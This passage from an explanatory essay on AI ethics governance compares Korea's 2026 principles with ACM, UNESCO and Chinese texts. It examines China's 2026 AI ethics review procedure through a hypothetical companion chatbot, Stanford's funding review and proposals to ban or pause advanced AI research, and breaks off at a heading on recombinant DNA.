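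*AIの進展に伴う課題と対応*, from Japan's communications ministry (総務省), sets out ten principles for AI businesses. Six of their headings also appear among Korea's seven principles: human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. These shared headings would not help a developer who sells in both countries with a question such as whether the company must publish its training data.

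"Transparency" can mean telling people that they are talking to a machine, explaining to an applicant why a system rejected her, opening the system to a regulator, or disclosing what the developer trained it on. A company can sincerely support the first and oppose the last. At the Korean forum, Kim Kyung-hoon, who leads AI safety at the internet company Kakao, welcomed national principles but objected to including training-data disclosure under transparency. Kim feared that this would influence an unsettled legislative debate, according to Money Today's *Draft of AI Ethics Principles Released* (2026). The final annex still asks suppliers to give "necessary" information about the source and use of copyrighted material, but Kakao and a novelist could both accept that wording and disagree about what information is necessary for any given book.

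Fairness hides at least as much disagreement, partly because its numerical definitions can conflict with one another.

### What four texts ask of a developer

The table sets out the ACM Code, the UNESCO Recommendation, China's Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence and the South Korean principles.

| Text | Addressed to | Asked of researchers and developers | When to hold back |
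|---|---|---|---|
| ACM Code, 2018 | Individual computing professionals, with extra duties for leaders | Avoid harm, report signs of risk, respect privacy, evaluate systems thoroughly, work only within one's competence | Do not deploy a system with unpredictable risks unless someone reassesses it frequently |
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | Governments first, then everyone involved in AI | Receive training in research ethics; include ethical considerations in designs, products and publications | No AI for social scoring or mass surveillance |
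| China's ethical norms, 2021 | People and organisations, sorted by activity | Review one's own work, improve data quality, make algorithms safer and more transparent, avoid bias | Stay out of research that violates ethics |
| South Korea's principles, 2026 | Suppliers, users, government and society | Check for bias, record key decisions, test against performance standards, prepare for misuse | Give people a way to limit or halt a system where needed |

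The ACM Code is the only one of the four written for employees. In its clause on harm, the Code tells professionals to report signs of danger and says it may be necessary to "blow the whistle" if their leaders do nothing. It also allows them to break a rule, even a legal one, for a compelling ethical reason, provided that they first consider challenging the rule through existing channels and accept responsibility afterwards. Its clause on machine learning calls for "extraordinary care". Read strictly, that clause would also require every developer of a large general-purpose model to reassess its risks constantly, since nobody can reliably predict them all.

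UNESCO's Recommendation has four values and ten principles, including proportionality and human oversight. Under proportionality, a developer should use an AI method only if it suits a legitimate aim and goes no further than that aim requires. Few other principles in these texts could lead someone to conclude that a project needs no AI. But UNESCO relies on governments to pass on most of the duties, so researchers whose governments do nothing will hear little about them.

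The expert group that wrote China's national principles of 2019 also wrote its norms of September 2021. The group set out six general norms and 18 specific ones under four headings: management, research and development, supply, and use. This arrangement is practical because researchers can go straight to the four norms on research, and companies selling products can go to the four on supply. The supply norms include telling users clearly that a product contains AI, giving them an easy way to stop using it, and preparing for emergencies. The weakness is that the research norms leave researchers to review themselves. China's 2026 rules assign that review to committees with fixed criteria.

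The Korean ministries' list of roles is the longest and has the least force. Article 27 of the country's AI Basic Act provides for the principles, but the ministries describe them as voluntary norms without legal effect. Unusually, the principles give users nearly as many roles as suppliers. The ministries expect users to check a system's output and not to blame it for their own decisions. Money Today's report on the final text treats this user responsibility as the text's main novelty. It makes sense for a doctor or a recruiter who relies on AI at work, but would be less welcome if suppliers began to cite it when their products fail.

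### Turning accountability into a rule

Under the Korean principle of accountability, AI actors should establish who is responsible when a problem occurs and see that victims get effective redress. Most people would agree with this but wouldn't know how to apply it. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on small loans, and the model turns down some people it should have accepted. A rule that the bank could apply needs a duty-holder, a trigger, a required act, evidence and a consequence.

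| Part | A rule for the bank | The Korean text |
|---|---|---|
| Duty-holder | The manager who approved the model's release | "AI actors"; the annex asks suppliers to assign roles and decision-making powers internally |
| Trigger | A refused applicant complains, or a monthly check of 200 refusals finds a mistake | "When a problem occurs", with no definition |
| Required act | Within ten working days, have a loan officer decide the case afresh, tell the applicant the result and the reason, and look for others with the same problem | Find the cause, correct it, and provide a way to claim redress quickly; no deadline |
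| Evidence | A log of the model version, both decisions, the reasons and the dates, which the bank's auditors read every quarter | Suppliers record key decisions and changes; nobody has to read the record |
| Consequence | If the manager misses the deadline, the model stops deciding loans until the auditors clear it | None |

A norm should assign its duty to one person, because members of a team can blame one another. That person should also have the power to switch the model off, since holding a junior engineer responsible for a decision made three levels above her would only make her a scapegoat.

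A complaint is the obvious trigger, but people don't complain if they don't know that a model rejected them or if they assume the bank was right. The monthly check is meant to catch those cases. A more sensitive trigger would catch more mistakes but give the loan officers too much paperwork, so the bank has to choose a threshold and accept criticism of it.

The penalty is for missing a deadline, not for a mistake by the model. If the manager lost her bonus for every mistake in the log, most mistakes would soon go unrecorded. Suspending the model costs the bank money, so directors have a reason to ask about deadlines before the auditors do.

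The rule still needs testing on cases. If the bank bought the model from a software company that updates it without notice, the manager cannot record which version was used to refuse the applicant. The bank's contract would have to require notice of every update. The rule also has no effect on a university group that developed the underlying model and gave it away. Researchers rarely meet the people their work affects, so a rule for them needs to apply earlier, such as at publication, and require something they can do then, such as stating which uses they have and have not tested.

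Compared with this rule, the Korean text describes the required act and part of the evidence fairly well, but it does not define the trigger, name an individual, set a deadline or specify any consequence. The ministries add that the annex should not be read as creating new duties.

Critics quickly pointed out that Korea's AI ethics principles are not binding. *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026) quotes Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs a centre for AI and data policy at Gachon University, as saying that "there are no sanctions for not following them". An industry official told Lee that the principles have little practical impact because companies already have to do most of what they describe. Civil society groups had asked for more at the August forum. *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 초안 공개…업계 "권리 보호·기업 지침 보강해야"* (김, 2026) reports that Lee Ji-eun, of the campaign group People's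 Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, wanted people to be told when AI affects them, to take part in decisions and to be able to object. She also wanted companies to audit their social effects independently. The final text covers notice, objections and redress in general terms, but does not require independent audits.

The government has promised a guide with concrete cases, self-assessment checklists for companies, and teaching materials, and it planned to publish the guide in the second half of 2026. These could supply much of what is missing, since a checklist can define a "problem", suggest a deadline and specify what to record. But a checklist creates no consequences for a company if nobody outside the company reads it.

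### When principles conflict

To find out whether hiring software rejects disabled applicants more often than others, a developer has to know who is disabled. Under the privacy principle, however, the developer should collect as little personal information as possible. The Korean annex mentions a similar problem with explanations, because a full account of how a system reached a decision helps people contest it but may also expose trade secrets or other people's data.

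Drafters could rank the principles in advance, so that two developers with the same case would reach the same answer. But a ranking that works in one case can be absurd in another. If privacy always came before safety, a hospital's system would have to withhold an unconscious patient's records from the ambulance crew.

The Korean ministries decline to rank conflicting principles, and recommend that the parties discuss each case and find a balance that suits it. This is sensible if the people affected take part. But when a developer has a release due on Friday, the applicant whom the system will reject isn't part of the discussion, and the developer decides alone, probably in favour of the release.

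The ACM also describes its Code as "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems", but gives professionals more guidance. It says that the public good is the paramount consideration, and that when groups have conflicting interests, the less advantaged should get more attention and priority. UNESCO wants an assessment in context, within the limits of human rights, which rules out some options before any balancing begins. In the hiring example, the ACM's guidance favours collecting the data, since disabled applicants stand to lose most from an untested system. UNESCO's limits would then restrict how the developer collects it, for instance by making disclosure voluntary and keeping the answers hidden from the people who hire.

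As in Quinn's case, the developer can often find an option that satisfies both principles well enough, but she may stop looking once one principle supports her position. Drafters can reduce this risk without ranking the principles by naming who decides conflicts and requiring written reasons that mention the overridden principle.

### Whose values

The people who draft a text also decide which conflicts it mentions, and for years they came from a few countries. In Jobin's sample, the United States and Britain produced more than a third of the documents, while African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations. UNESCO's Recommendation did much to correct this, since all 193 member states at the time adopted it. But several of those states run large surveillance programmes, so their agreement to a text that opposes mass surveillance offers little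 reassurance.

China released its own plan on 17 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, under the guidance of its industry ministry and other parties, according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026). The plan covers ethical governance throughout a system's life, precautions that vary with risk, and cooperation with developing countries. It calls on countries to act "in light of their national conditions". This is a fair demand for governments that had no part in the earlier documents, because a rule that assumes a well-funded data protection authority is useless in a country without one. Under the same wording, however, a government could also decide that its national conditions call for less privacy.

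Representation is a problem within countries too. At the Korean forum, Hong Yun-hui, who heads the non-profit Muui, said the draft treated disabled people and minorities more as citizens with rights than earlier texts had. But Hong objected to the Korean word for "inclusiveness", which can suggest that the majority is doing them a favour, and proposed using a more neutral word or naming accessibility in the principle. The ministries kept the word, but the final principle includes a sentence on equal access to AI, which the annex labels "accessibility".

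Kim Hyun-ju of the Korea AI and software industry association said that small firms cannot afford staff to work on AI ethics, and asked for a detailed guide and an online advice service. This shortage also affects who helps write the norms. A company like Kakao can send its head of AI safety to a forum, while a firm of six people will probably learn about the principles from a customer. Drafters who rely on written comments therefore hear most from organisations that can pay someone to write them. They could partly correct for this by interviewing people who have lost a loan or a job because of an automated decision, but interviews take longer than inviting comments online.

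### The case for vague principles

Principles too vague to oppose have advantages. They make wide agreement possible, and critics can quote them to a government that has signed them. They also last longer than detailed requirements. The Korean guidelines of 2020 rested on human dignity, the public good and the purpose of technology. The ministries had replaced the third and rewritten the more detailed requirements by 2026, but they kept the first two.

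Choi, who pointed out the lack of sanctions, doesn't think the principles should be much more prescriptive. He argues in *Korea sets national principles for AI ethics* (Lee, 2026) that ethical questions differ so much between systems, services and industries that a single detailed set of rules would lose its practical value. He wants companies and industries to write the concrete codes, and some organisations have begun to write their own. On 7 September, two weeks after the announcement, the National Research Foundation of Korea, which funds research, adopted seven principles for its own use of AI and tied them to the national values (박, 2026, *NRF, 연구관리 행정 업무에 적용할 7개 AI 윤리원칙 제시*). In October Kakao published principles called Spirit and a guide to carrying them out called Norma, which covers its AI services from planning to operation (박, 2026, *AI 에이전트 확산 대응"…카카오, 윤리 원칙·이행 가이드 공개*).

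However, principles too vague to be broken don't protect anyone. Each company can adopt the least demanding reading and truthfully claim to comply, which makes such principles ideal for ethics washing. They can also delay better rules. A ministry official argued at the forum that the government will not need further regulation if people follow the principles properly. To act on that argument, the government would have to know whether people are following them, and it can't find out from a text that doesn't define "problem" or require anyone to read the records.

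An experiment on the ACM Code suggests that more precise wording doesn't guarantee better conduct either. But it does let outsiders see when someone has fallen short. The sensible arrangement is to keep the general principles and make particular people write the detailed rules by a fixed date. South Korea has the principles and has named the documents that should follow. To keep the principles and documents connected, Kakao's Kim suggested at the forum that companies use the checklists and impact assessments and report the problems they run into, and that the government revise the principles in response. This would only work if companies reported problems that embarrass them, and the text contains no incentive to do so.

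## Reviewing research projects before they begin

Researchers apply written norms to their own work, but in an ethics review a committee judges the project while they can still change the design or drop the idea. In spring 2026 China made these reviews compulsory for much of its AI research and development, in companies as well as universities, and published the procedure in enough detail to show how a project moves through it.

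Suppose a laboratory at a Chinese university wants to build a companion chatbot for lonely students. The chatbot will remember what students tell it, speak to them affectionately, and message anyone who has not written to it for a day. The researchers plan to test whether using it for three months makes 200 volunteers feel less lonely. They know that some volunteers may come to depend on it.

### The 2026 Measures and their forerunners

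In March 2022 the general offices of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics. This policy document called for a national ethics society, which opened at Fudan University in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *推动科技向上向善 中国科技伦理学会成立* (2026). In 2023 ten government bodies turned the policy into a review procedure for every field of science, including AI. The rules took effect that December, and AGORA's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023) translates them into English.

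The Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial) followed in early April 2026. Ten bodies issued them, including the industry and science ministries, the internet regulator, the central bank and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. In Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*, Wu Qi, a researcher at the Pangoal Institution, called the measures China's first regulation specifically on AI ethics review.

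China's new rules on AI ethics review don't replace the 2023 Measures, which still apply to anything the new rules don't cover. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* translates all 37 articles of the new rules, but the size of the committee, the majority it needs and the make-up of the outside panels are set out only in the 2023 Measures.

The draft of the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, listed respect for intellectual property among its principles but not privacy. The final version replaces that principle with privacy, which is a better priority for a project that will store students' confessions.

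### Who has to apply

The Measures cover AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development, even if the project has no human subjects. For example, a team that trains a hiring model on purchased data would have to apply for review if the model might discriminate. Many American institutional review boards would decline to review the same project. The chatbot is in scope under almost any interpretation, since it could affect the students' health.

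However, a project is reviewed only if someone first notices the risk. Under the 2023 Measures, the committee writes a method for assessing ethical risk, and the project's leader carries out the assessment. A leader who sees no risk in a friendly chatbot will not apply for review. Anyone may report a project that skipped its review, but outsiders rarely know what a laboratory is planning.

Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies are responsible for reviewing their own AI projects. Geopolitechs takes this to mean that all of them must set up a committee. But the relevant article refers back to the 2023 Measures, which require organisations to set one up if their work involves "sensitive" areas of ethics. Neither text defines a sensitive area, so a company that makes route-planning software could argue that it needs a committee or that it doesn't.

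### A committee of colleagues

A committee has at least seven members, who serve renewable terms of up to five years. They must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law, as well as people of different genders and people from outside the organisation. Five members from the different specialisms make a quorum.

Any decision needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present. At a meeting of five, that means four votes, so two members can block either an approval or a refusal. A committee that splits three to two therefore can't decide, and will most likely ask the researchers for changes.

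The university chooses the committee's members, pays for their office and stands to gain from the project, which makes their independence doubtful. To address this, the rules require the university to give the committee staff, premises and money and to let it work independently. Members with a conflict of interest must withdraw. The authorities can punish members who help applicants falsify documents and anyone who obstructs a review.

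These provisions guard against fraud and bullying better than against ordinary loyalty between colleagues. A computer scientist on the committee may work on the same corridor as the chatbot team and have her own proposal due for review next month, and she can be lenient without breaking any rule. More outsiders would help, but the text sets no minimum, and a university could probably comply with two on a committee of seven.

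An organisation without a suitable committee can apply to a service centre, and a researcher with no employer has to use one. Local authorities and government departments may set up these centres at existing organisations and then supervise them. A centre has full-time staff and can sell or provide services including reviews, expert re-examination, training and advice.

This arrangement is sensible for small companies, because a start-up with twelve employees can't easily find a lawyer, an ethicist and several AI specialists who aren't working on the product. A centre that reviews fifty chatbots a year will also learn which promises developers tend to break.

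Still, the centres have their own conflicts of interest. A centre is not allowed to both review and re-examine the same project, but the Measures don't stop it from advising a company on its application and then reviewing that application. They also don't specify who pays for the review, or whether applicants may choose their centre. If applicants pay and choose, strict centres will lose customers to lenient ones.

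### The file and the six criteria

The laboratory's application has three parts. The first is a project plan, which covers the aims, staff, funding, how the algorithm works, the sources of data, the tests, the intended product and its expected users. The second is an assessment of ethical risks, with plans for monitoring them and handling emergencies. The third is a signed promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity. Because the students are research participants, the 2023 Measures also call for consent forms.

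The risk assessment has to cover both the experiment and the expected use of the technology. By contrast, American review boards are meant to leave expected use aside. If the laboratory hopes that a company will one day sell its chatbot to teenagers, the committee can ask how the chatbot would affect them.

The committee may predict this badly, but the procedure partly makes up for it. Applicants have to plan for monitoring, and the committee can revise its judgment when it reviews the project again a few months later.

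The committee then decides whether to accept the application. If documents are missing, it has to list them all at once, so the laboratory doesn't lose a week to each new request. After acceptance, the reviewers concentrate on six criteria. The right-hand column of the table shows how each one applies to the chatbot.

| Criterion | What reviewers examine | A question for the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
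| Human well-being | Scientific and social value; whether the benefits justify the risks | What happens to an attached student when the three months end? |
| Fairness | Choice of training data; protection against bias, discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation" | Does the chatbot understand students who write in a second language? |
| Controllability | Reliability in unusual situations; users' power to intervene; emergency plans | How does it respond to someone who mentions suicide? |
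| Transparency | Disclosure of purpose, workings and risks; efforts to make the system explainable | Do students know that the researchers designed the affection? |
| Accountability | Logs that make each stage traceable; qualified staff | Could the team reconstruct a conversation that did harm? |
| Privacy | Protection of data from collection to use | Who can read the conversations, and for how long? |

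Some of these criteria conflict, and the Measures don't rank them. Complete logs would help the team find out why the chatbot gave bad advice, but they would also create an archive of 200 students' private thoughts. A reasonable committee might accept encrypted logs that two named people can open after a complaint, and require the laboratory to delete them soon after the study.

The criteria also have no thresholds, so two competent committees could disagree on whether the same answer about suicide was good enough. At the ethics society's first annual meeting, the policy scholar Jiang Xiaojuan said that the field has enough consensus but too little action, and that its principles lack concrete measures. Science and Technology Daily's *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理* (2026) reports that Jiang wanted markets, civil society and citizens to share in governing technology, while the government controls the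 most important prohibitions.

The society might supply some of the missing detail, since the Measures allow scientific associations to write review guidelines for their own fields. The China Association for Science and Technology, which supervises the society, is one of the ten bodies that issued the Measures.

### Decision and appeal

The committee has 30 calendar days to decide from the day it accepts the application. It can extend the deadline in a complicated case if it announces how long it needs, and the text sets no upper limit on the extension.

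The committee can approve the project, refuse it, or ask for changes and review it again. Geopolitechs translates the last option as "approval after modification", which sounds like a conditional yes, but the Chinese wording requires a second review. *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (industry ministry's science and technology department, 2026) repeats that wording in its explanation of the rules. If the committee asks the laboratory to add a suicide helpline to the chatbot, the laboratory must return for another review before it starts recruiting.

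The committee must suggest changes or give reasons for a refusal. An applicant has three working days to appeal. If the committee finds the grounds sufficient, it has seven working days to make a new decision. The 2023 Measures also allowed appeals but set no deadline for them.

Three working days is very little time to prepare an appeal. If the committee refused the chatbot because the team had no clinical psychologist, the laboratory would have to find one, agree on her role and write the appeal in that time. The same committee also hears the appeal. Its members know the project well, but they have little reason to find that they were wrong, and neither text lets the applicant appeal further to anyone outside the committee.

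### Shorter and longer routes

| Route | When it applies | Who reviews | Time limit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Most projects | A meeting of at least five members | 30 days, extendable | Usually within 12 months |
| Simplified | Everyday levels of risk, small changes to an approved plan, or a follow-up without major changes | At least two members chosen by the chair | 30 days, extendable | The committee sets the frequency |
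| Emergency | Public emergencies | The committee, with relevant specialists | 72 hours | The committee steps up its checks |
| Expert re-examination | Listed projects that have passed the first review | An outside panel | 30 further days | Usually within six months |

The two reviewers on the simplified route can approve a project but can't refuse it. If either objects or has doubts, or if they disagree, the project goes to a full meeting. This is a good safeguard as long as the chair doesn't always choose the most lenient reviewers.

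The chatbot team would probably lose an argument that the risk is no greater than in daily life, where students form unhappy attachments all the time. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists emotional dependence among the increasingly prominent risks that created a need for the reviews.

The simplified route would be more useful to the team later on, because AI developers change their systems constantly and a full review of each change would halt the work. A new background colour is a small change. Replacing the chatbot's language model may take only one line of code, but the new model could flatter users more or handle a crisis worse. The committee would do well to decide in advance which changes count as small, because a programmer under pressure will tend to judge by the amount of work involved.

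Emergency reviews are for public emergencies such as epidemics, when waiting a month might lead to deaths, and a rival's product launch does not qualify. For a listed high-risk project, the committee should finish its part within 36 hours. The 2023 Measures count the outside experts' review toward the 72-hour limit, so the experts would have about a day and a half. The Measures also forbid using an emergency as an excuse to avoid review or lower its standards.

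### Does the chatbot need a second review?

Three kinds of project need expert re-examination after they pass the committee:

- human–machine fusion systems with a strong effect on people's behaviour, emotions, life and health;
- models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or steer social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

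Officials can change this list as needed, but so far they have been cautious about adding to it. All three entries appeared in almost the same words in the 2023 Measures, which listed seven kinds of research. The other four concerned new species, human stem cells in animal embryos, changes to inherited genes, and implants that connect the brain to a computer. The 2026 Measures therefore gave AI its own procedure without sending any new kind of AI project to the experts. SESEC compares the list to the risk categories in the European Union's AI Act, but notes that the list only triggers an extra review and doesn't classify AI systems in general.

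It is unclear whether the chatbot is on the list. It fits half of the first description well, because it is meant to affect emotions strongly, but a program on a student's phone may not count as a "fusion" of human and machine. The ministry's explanation repeats that phrase without defining it. The phrase could refer only to equipment joined to the body, such as a powered limb or a headset that reads brain signals, or it could include any system that a person interacts with closely for months. The 2023 list had a separate item for clinical studies of brain implants, so fusion presumably means more than implants, but that doesn't prove it includes chatbots.

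The text also does not define a strong effect. AGORA's translation of the 2023 list uses "or", which would make an effect on emotions enough by itself, while Geopolitechs' translation of the 2026 list uses "and". The Chinese sentence has "and" followed by a word like "etc.", so it reads more like a set of examples than a test with several parts.

The other two items could also apply to the chatbot, depending on its design. Two hundred conversations about loneliness will not mobilise the public, but a version with ten million users could, for example by recommending a boycott to all of them at once. And if the chatbot decides by itself when to alert a suicidal student's family, it makes an autonomous decision where there is a risk to health. The laboratory could avoid that item by removing the feature, but this might well make the chatbot more dangerous.

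The university's own committee decides whether the project is on the list. This is a weak point in the design because it lets the employer's committee control access to the independent experts. Since the wording is so uncertain, the committee should refer the chatbot project to those experts. An unnecessary second review would delay the laboratory by a month, which is less serious than leaving the decision about vulnerable students to their own university.

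### Sixty days on paper

A university that belongs directly to a central government body applies to the responsible department for the re-examination, and other universities apply to their provincial authority. The authority sets up a panel of at least five respected specialists, together with experts in areas such as ethics and law. Members of the first committee can't serve on the panel, and the experts must declare any interest in the project.

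The panel checks whether the first committee followed the rules and whether its opinion was reasonable. In judging reasonableness, the experts should consider the needs of technological development and the state of Chinese science. This could help a project that serves a national priority win approval, even if its risks would lead the panel to reject an ordinary project. The panel can only approve or disapprove, and either decision requires the votes of two-thirds of all its members. The decision then returns to the university's committee, which issues the final version based on the panel's opinion.

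Suppose the committee accepts the complete application on 1 March. It has until 31 March to reach a first decision. If the university applies for re-examination on 31 March, the experts have until 30 April to reply. If the committee then confirms the approval at once, the first follow-up should take place by the end of October. If the committee decides that the chatbot is not on the list, the team could start a month earlier, and the committee could wait until the following March to follow up.

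Sixty days is optimistic because it leaves out the weeks spent preparing the file, any extension, a second review after changes, and the days between stages. The extra time hardly matters for a university study that will run for years, but it is a serious delay for a company that wants to release a product within a few months. Such a company may be tempted to describe its product in a way that keeps it off the list.

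The follow-up interval is a bigger problem for this study. The test runs for three months from May, so if the committee waits the full six months it is allowed before following up, it will first ask about emotional dependence after the test has ended. In the meantime, the project's leader must report changes in risk, and the committee can suspend or end the study. But six months is only the maximum interval, so the committee should also ask for a check after the first month.

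### The exemption for systems already under regulation

Under Article 26, developers can skip expert re-examination for activities that need registration, filing or approval under China's rules on deep synthesis (which includes deepfakes), recommendation algorithms and generative AI services. Those regulatory requirements must include compliance with ethical requirements. The developer still needs a first review by a committee or service centre.

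The ministry says the reason is to lighten the burden on companies. Having two groups of officials ask a company the same questions would be wasteful, and a regulator who controls access to the market has more power than a panel of professors.

However, the exemption might cover a company that releases a companion chatbot to millions of people but probably not a laboratory that tests a similar prototype on 200 volunteers, because China's rules on generative AI services apply to services offered to the public. Whether this is acceptable depends on how carefully the other regulator examines emotional dependence, since a check for illegal content would not reveal whether a chatbot makes it hard for a lonely person to end a conversation.

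### Public order

The scope of the Measures refers to public order, alongside human dignity and health. CSET summarised the draft as requiring committees to confirm that a technology does not "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". This is CSET's interpretation, not the wording of the rules, but it describes a real problem with ethics review in a one-party state.

If a researcher builds a tool that helps tenants find each other and organise a petition, the tool may need expert re-examination because it can mobilise people. The provincial authority would appoint the experts, even if the petition were about that authority.

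The list has some justification, though. A program that runs thousands of fake accounts to spread a rumour can also mobilise public opinion, and reviewers in a democracy might well want to see it before it starts. But the wording does not distinguish between the fake accounts and the tenants.

Public order also isn't among the six criteria, such as well-being and fairness, that the committee is supposed to apply during a review. It only helps determine which projects need one, although applicants must also obey the constitution and the law. Members acting in good faith could approve the tenants' tool, but they work under official supervision and have little to gain from a brave decision. Committees must explain a refusal to the applicant, but the Measures don't require them to publish their reasons, so outsiders would struggle to find out whether a committee had protected the tenants or the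 officials.

### Stanford's condition for funding

Stanford releases money from certain AI grant programmes only after a project has completed the university's Ethics and Society Review. Applicants submit a statement about the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. The grant programme judges scientific merit in the usual way, then a panel of academics from several disciplines reads the statements of the projects the programme wants to fund and sends comments. If the panel has serious concerns, the researchers have to respond or revise their plans.

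The chatbot team would find this process gentler than the Chinese one. The panel exists mainly to help researchers improve their projects, and it reviews each project while the researchers are already waiting for a grant decision. Stanford's institutional review board would still protect the 200 volunteers, while the panel would consider everyone who might use the chatbot later.

Bernstein and colleagues reported on 41 proposals from the scheme's first year. The issues the panel raised most often were harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of affected people in the research, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% felt the review had influenced their project's design. All the respondents were willing to submit future projects, and they wanted more help thinking through ethical problems.

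These results are encouraging for a new procedure, especially the researchers' willingness to go through it again, since researchers often complain about paperwork. But the 58% is a weak measure of what the review achieved. The researchers were describing their own conduct to colleagues who ran the scheme and had an interest in its success. "Influenced" could mean that they abandoned a dangerous feature or that they added a paragraph on fairness. Some would probably have made the same changes after an informal conversation. The survey must also have been small, since there were only 41 proposals.

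A better study would have outsiders compare the research plans from before and after the review without knowing which was which. It could then check two years later whether the researchers had done what they promised. Better still, the university could give half of the proposals the panel's comments at once and the other half only a standard form, and compare the results, though some projects would then go ahead with less scrutiny.

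The larger limitation is that Stanford teams with other funding can avoid the panel, and companies are not subject to it at all. China's committees cover both universities and companies, but they are much more closely tied to the state. Stanford's method seems easier to copy, because any funder can withhold money until a review is complete, without a new law.

### Whether reviewers understand the projects

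In China, the medical ethicist Liu Junrong, of Guangzhou Medical University, has complained that review committees vary in ability. Zhang Fan (2026) reports in *AI与伦理*, from a medical ethics conference in Hefei, that Liu wants members to know both ethical theory and the relevant science. Nobody knows every field, so a committee without the right specialist should at least hire an independent adviser.

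The Measures let a committee invite advisers, but advisers can't vote. The committee reviewing the chatbot might have a lawyer, a philosopher and three engineers, and invite a psychologist who has treated people for emotional dependence. The psychologist could explain that the daily message is the most harmful part of the design, and the five members, who know less about the subject, could still vote to keep it. The rule keeps the committee responsible for its decision, but in a case like this a permanent seat for a psychologist would be wiser.

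Organisations that work together on a project may also recognise each other's reviews. This saves time and could let a small institute rely on a stronger committee elsewhere. But it could also lead organisations to look for the easiest committee. Liu supports mutual recognition as a way to work faster without losing quality, but warns that it doesn't remove the need for review.

Experts also lack some of the knowledge that users have. The historian of medicine Zhang Daqing, quoted in the same article, points out that institutions often leave out older people and others with little access to digital technology when making rules for medical AI. The Measures reserve places on the committee for specialists and outsiders, but none for the people who will use the system. A lonely student might notice things about the chatbot that no professor would think of, such as how it feels when an affectionate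 companion goes offline for maintenance.

Committees can practise reviewing AI studies on mock proposals, such as those produced by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, without delaying anyone's work. Mock proposals could also be used to test whether committees make consistent decisions. If ten committees received the same mock chatbot proposal and five refused it, approval would depend mostly on where applicants worked, and the government would know that its criteria needed more detail.

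### What the pilot has produced

China set out to improve the procedure through a pilot from 1 June to 30 November 2026. It took place in one or two cities in each provincial-level region that hosts a national pilot zone for AI. According to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, the cities were to build committees and service centres, carry out reviews with existing guidelines on AI risk, and turn what worked into technical standards. The pilot as a whole was supposed to produce more than five standards and a database of cases.

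Provincial authorities also had to conduct at least three expert re-examinations and use the experience to update the list of high-risk projects. Three cases are too few to show how a panel should treat brain headsets, recommendation systems and self-driving vehicles, but they might be enough to settle the meaning of "fusion" if one involved a companion chatbot.

On 26 August, China's industry ministry told a press conference that it was organising AI ethics reviews and services in several cities. The Beijing News's *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026) does not give the number of cities, reviews or refusals. The ministry also announced that China had developed nearly 200 important AI standards, but that figure covers AI in general and is little help in assessing the pilot.

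The cities were due to submit summary reports when the pilot ended on 30 November. As of early December, the ministry does not appear to have published any results. Universities and companies must also report on their committees' work through a national registration platform by 31 March each year, so officials should have much more information by next spring.

The cities have an incentive to write positive reports, because those that perform well receive publicity, favourable policies and funding. An official who wants the funding will find it easier to write about a new service centre than about a committee that approved a harmful product, even though the ministry could learn more from the committee's mistake. The ministry could reduce this problem by rewarding cities for documenting their failures well.

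The more useful figures are how many projects the committees changed or refused, how long applicants waited, how often the experts disagreed with a committee, and what happened to the approved projects six months later. A count of reviews would show only that the committees had met. The chatbot laboratory would benefit most from a published case that gives the committee's reasons, because it could then find out, before waiting a month for a second review, whether it needs one.

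## Deciding which research goals to rule out or slow down

A review committee judges one project at a time, so when it rejects one, a team at another university can still build the same thing. A norm that rules out or slows work on a research goal applies to everyone pursuing that goal, however carefully they work. Such norms are rare in AI, where most ethics texts cover how developers should work but leave the choice of goals to them.

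### Four ways to limit a goal

The mildest kind of norm states what research should aim for. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a conference at Asilomar in California that produced 23 AI principles. The first is that researchers should aim to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". It leaves researchers to define "beneficial" and decide whose benefit counts, and they nearly always believe that their own work is beneficial. A funder could give the principle more force by rejecting applicants who can't say who would benefit from their research.

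A prohibition rules out a line of work altogether. The drafters have to describe the work precisely enough that researchers know in advance whether they are doing it, and a body with authority over all of those researchers, usually a legislature, has to adopt the ban. In October 2025 the same institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. But the same code that makes training 10% faster could contribute to superintelligence or to a cheaper translation app. The institute's statement also doesn't specify who would decide that scientists agreed.

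Drafters can instead let work continue up to a threshold and require safeguards before anyone passes it. China's list of AI projects that need expert re-examination is a simple version, which describes the projects instead of setting a numerical threshold. A full version needs to specify what is measured, what level counts as the threshold, what standard the safeguards must meet, and who decides whether they meet it. If the developer decides, the people who most want to continue are judging whether they can.

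The last option is to slow the work with a pause, a compulsory wait or a cap on computing power. The drafters must then define which activities stop, when they stop and what allows them to restart. In an open letter in March 2023, the institute asked all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Thousands of people signed, but no major laboratory paused and no government imposed a moratorium.

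### Recombinant DNA

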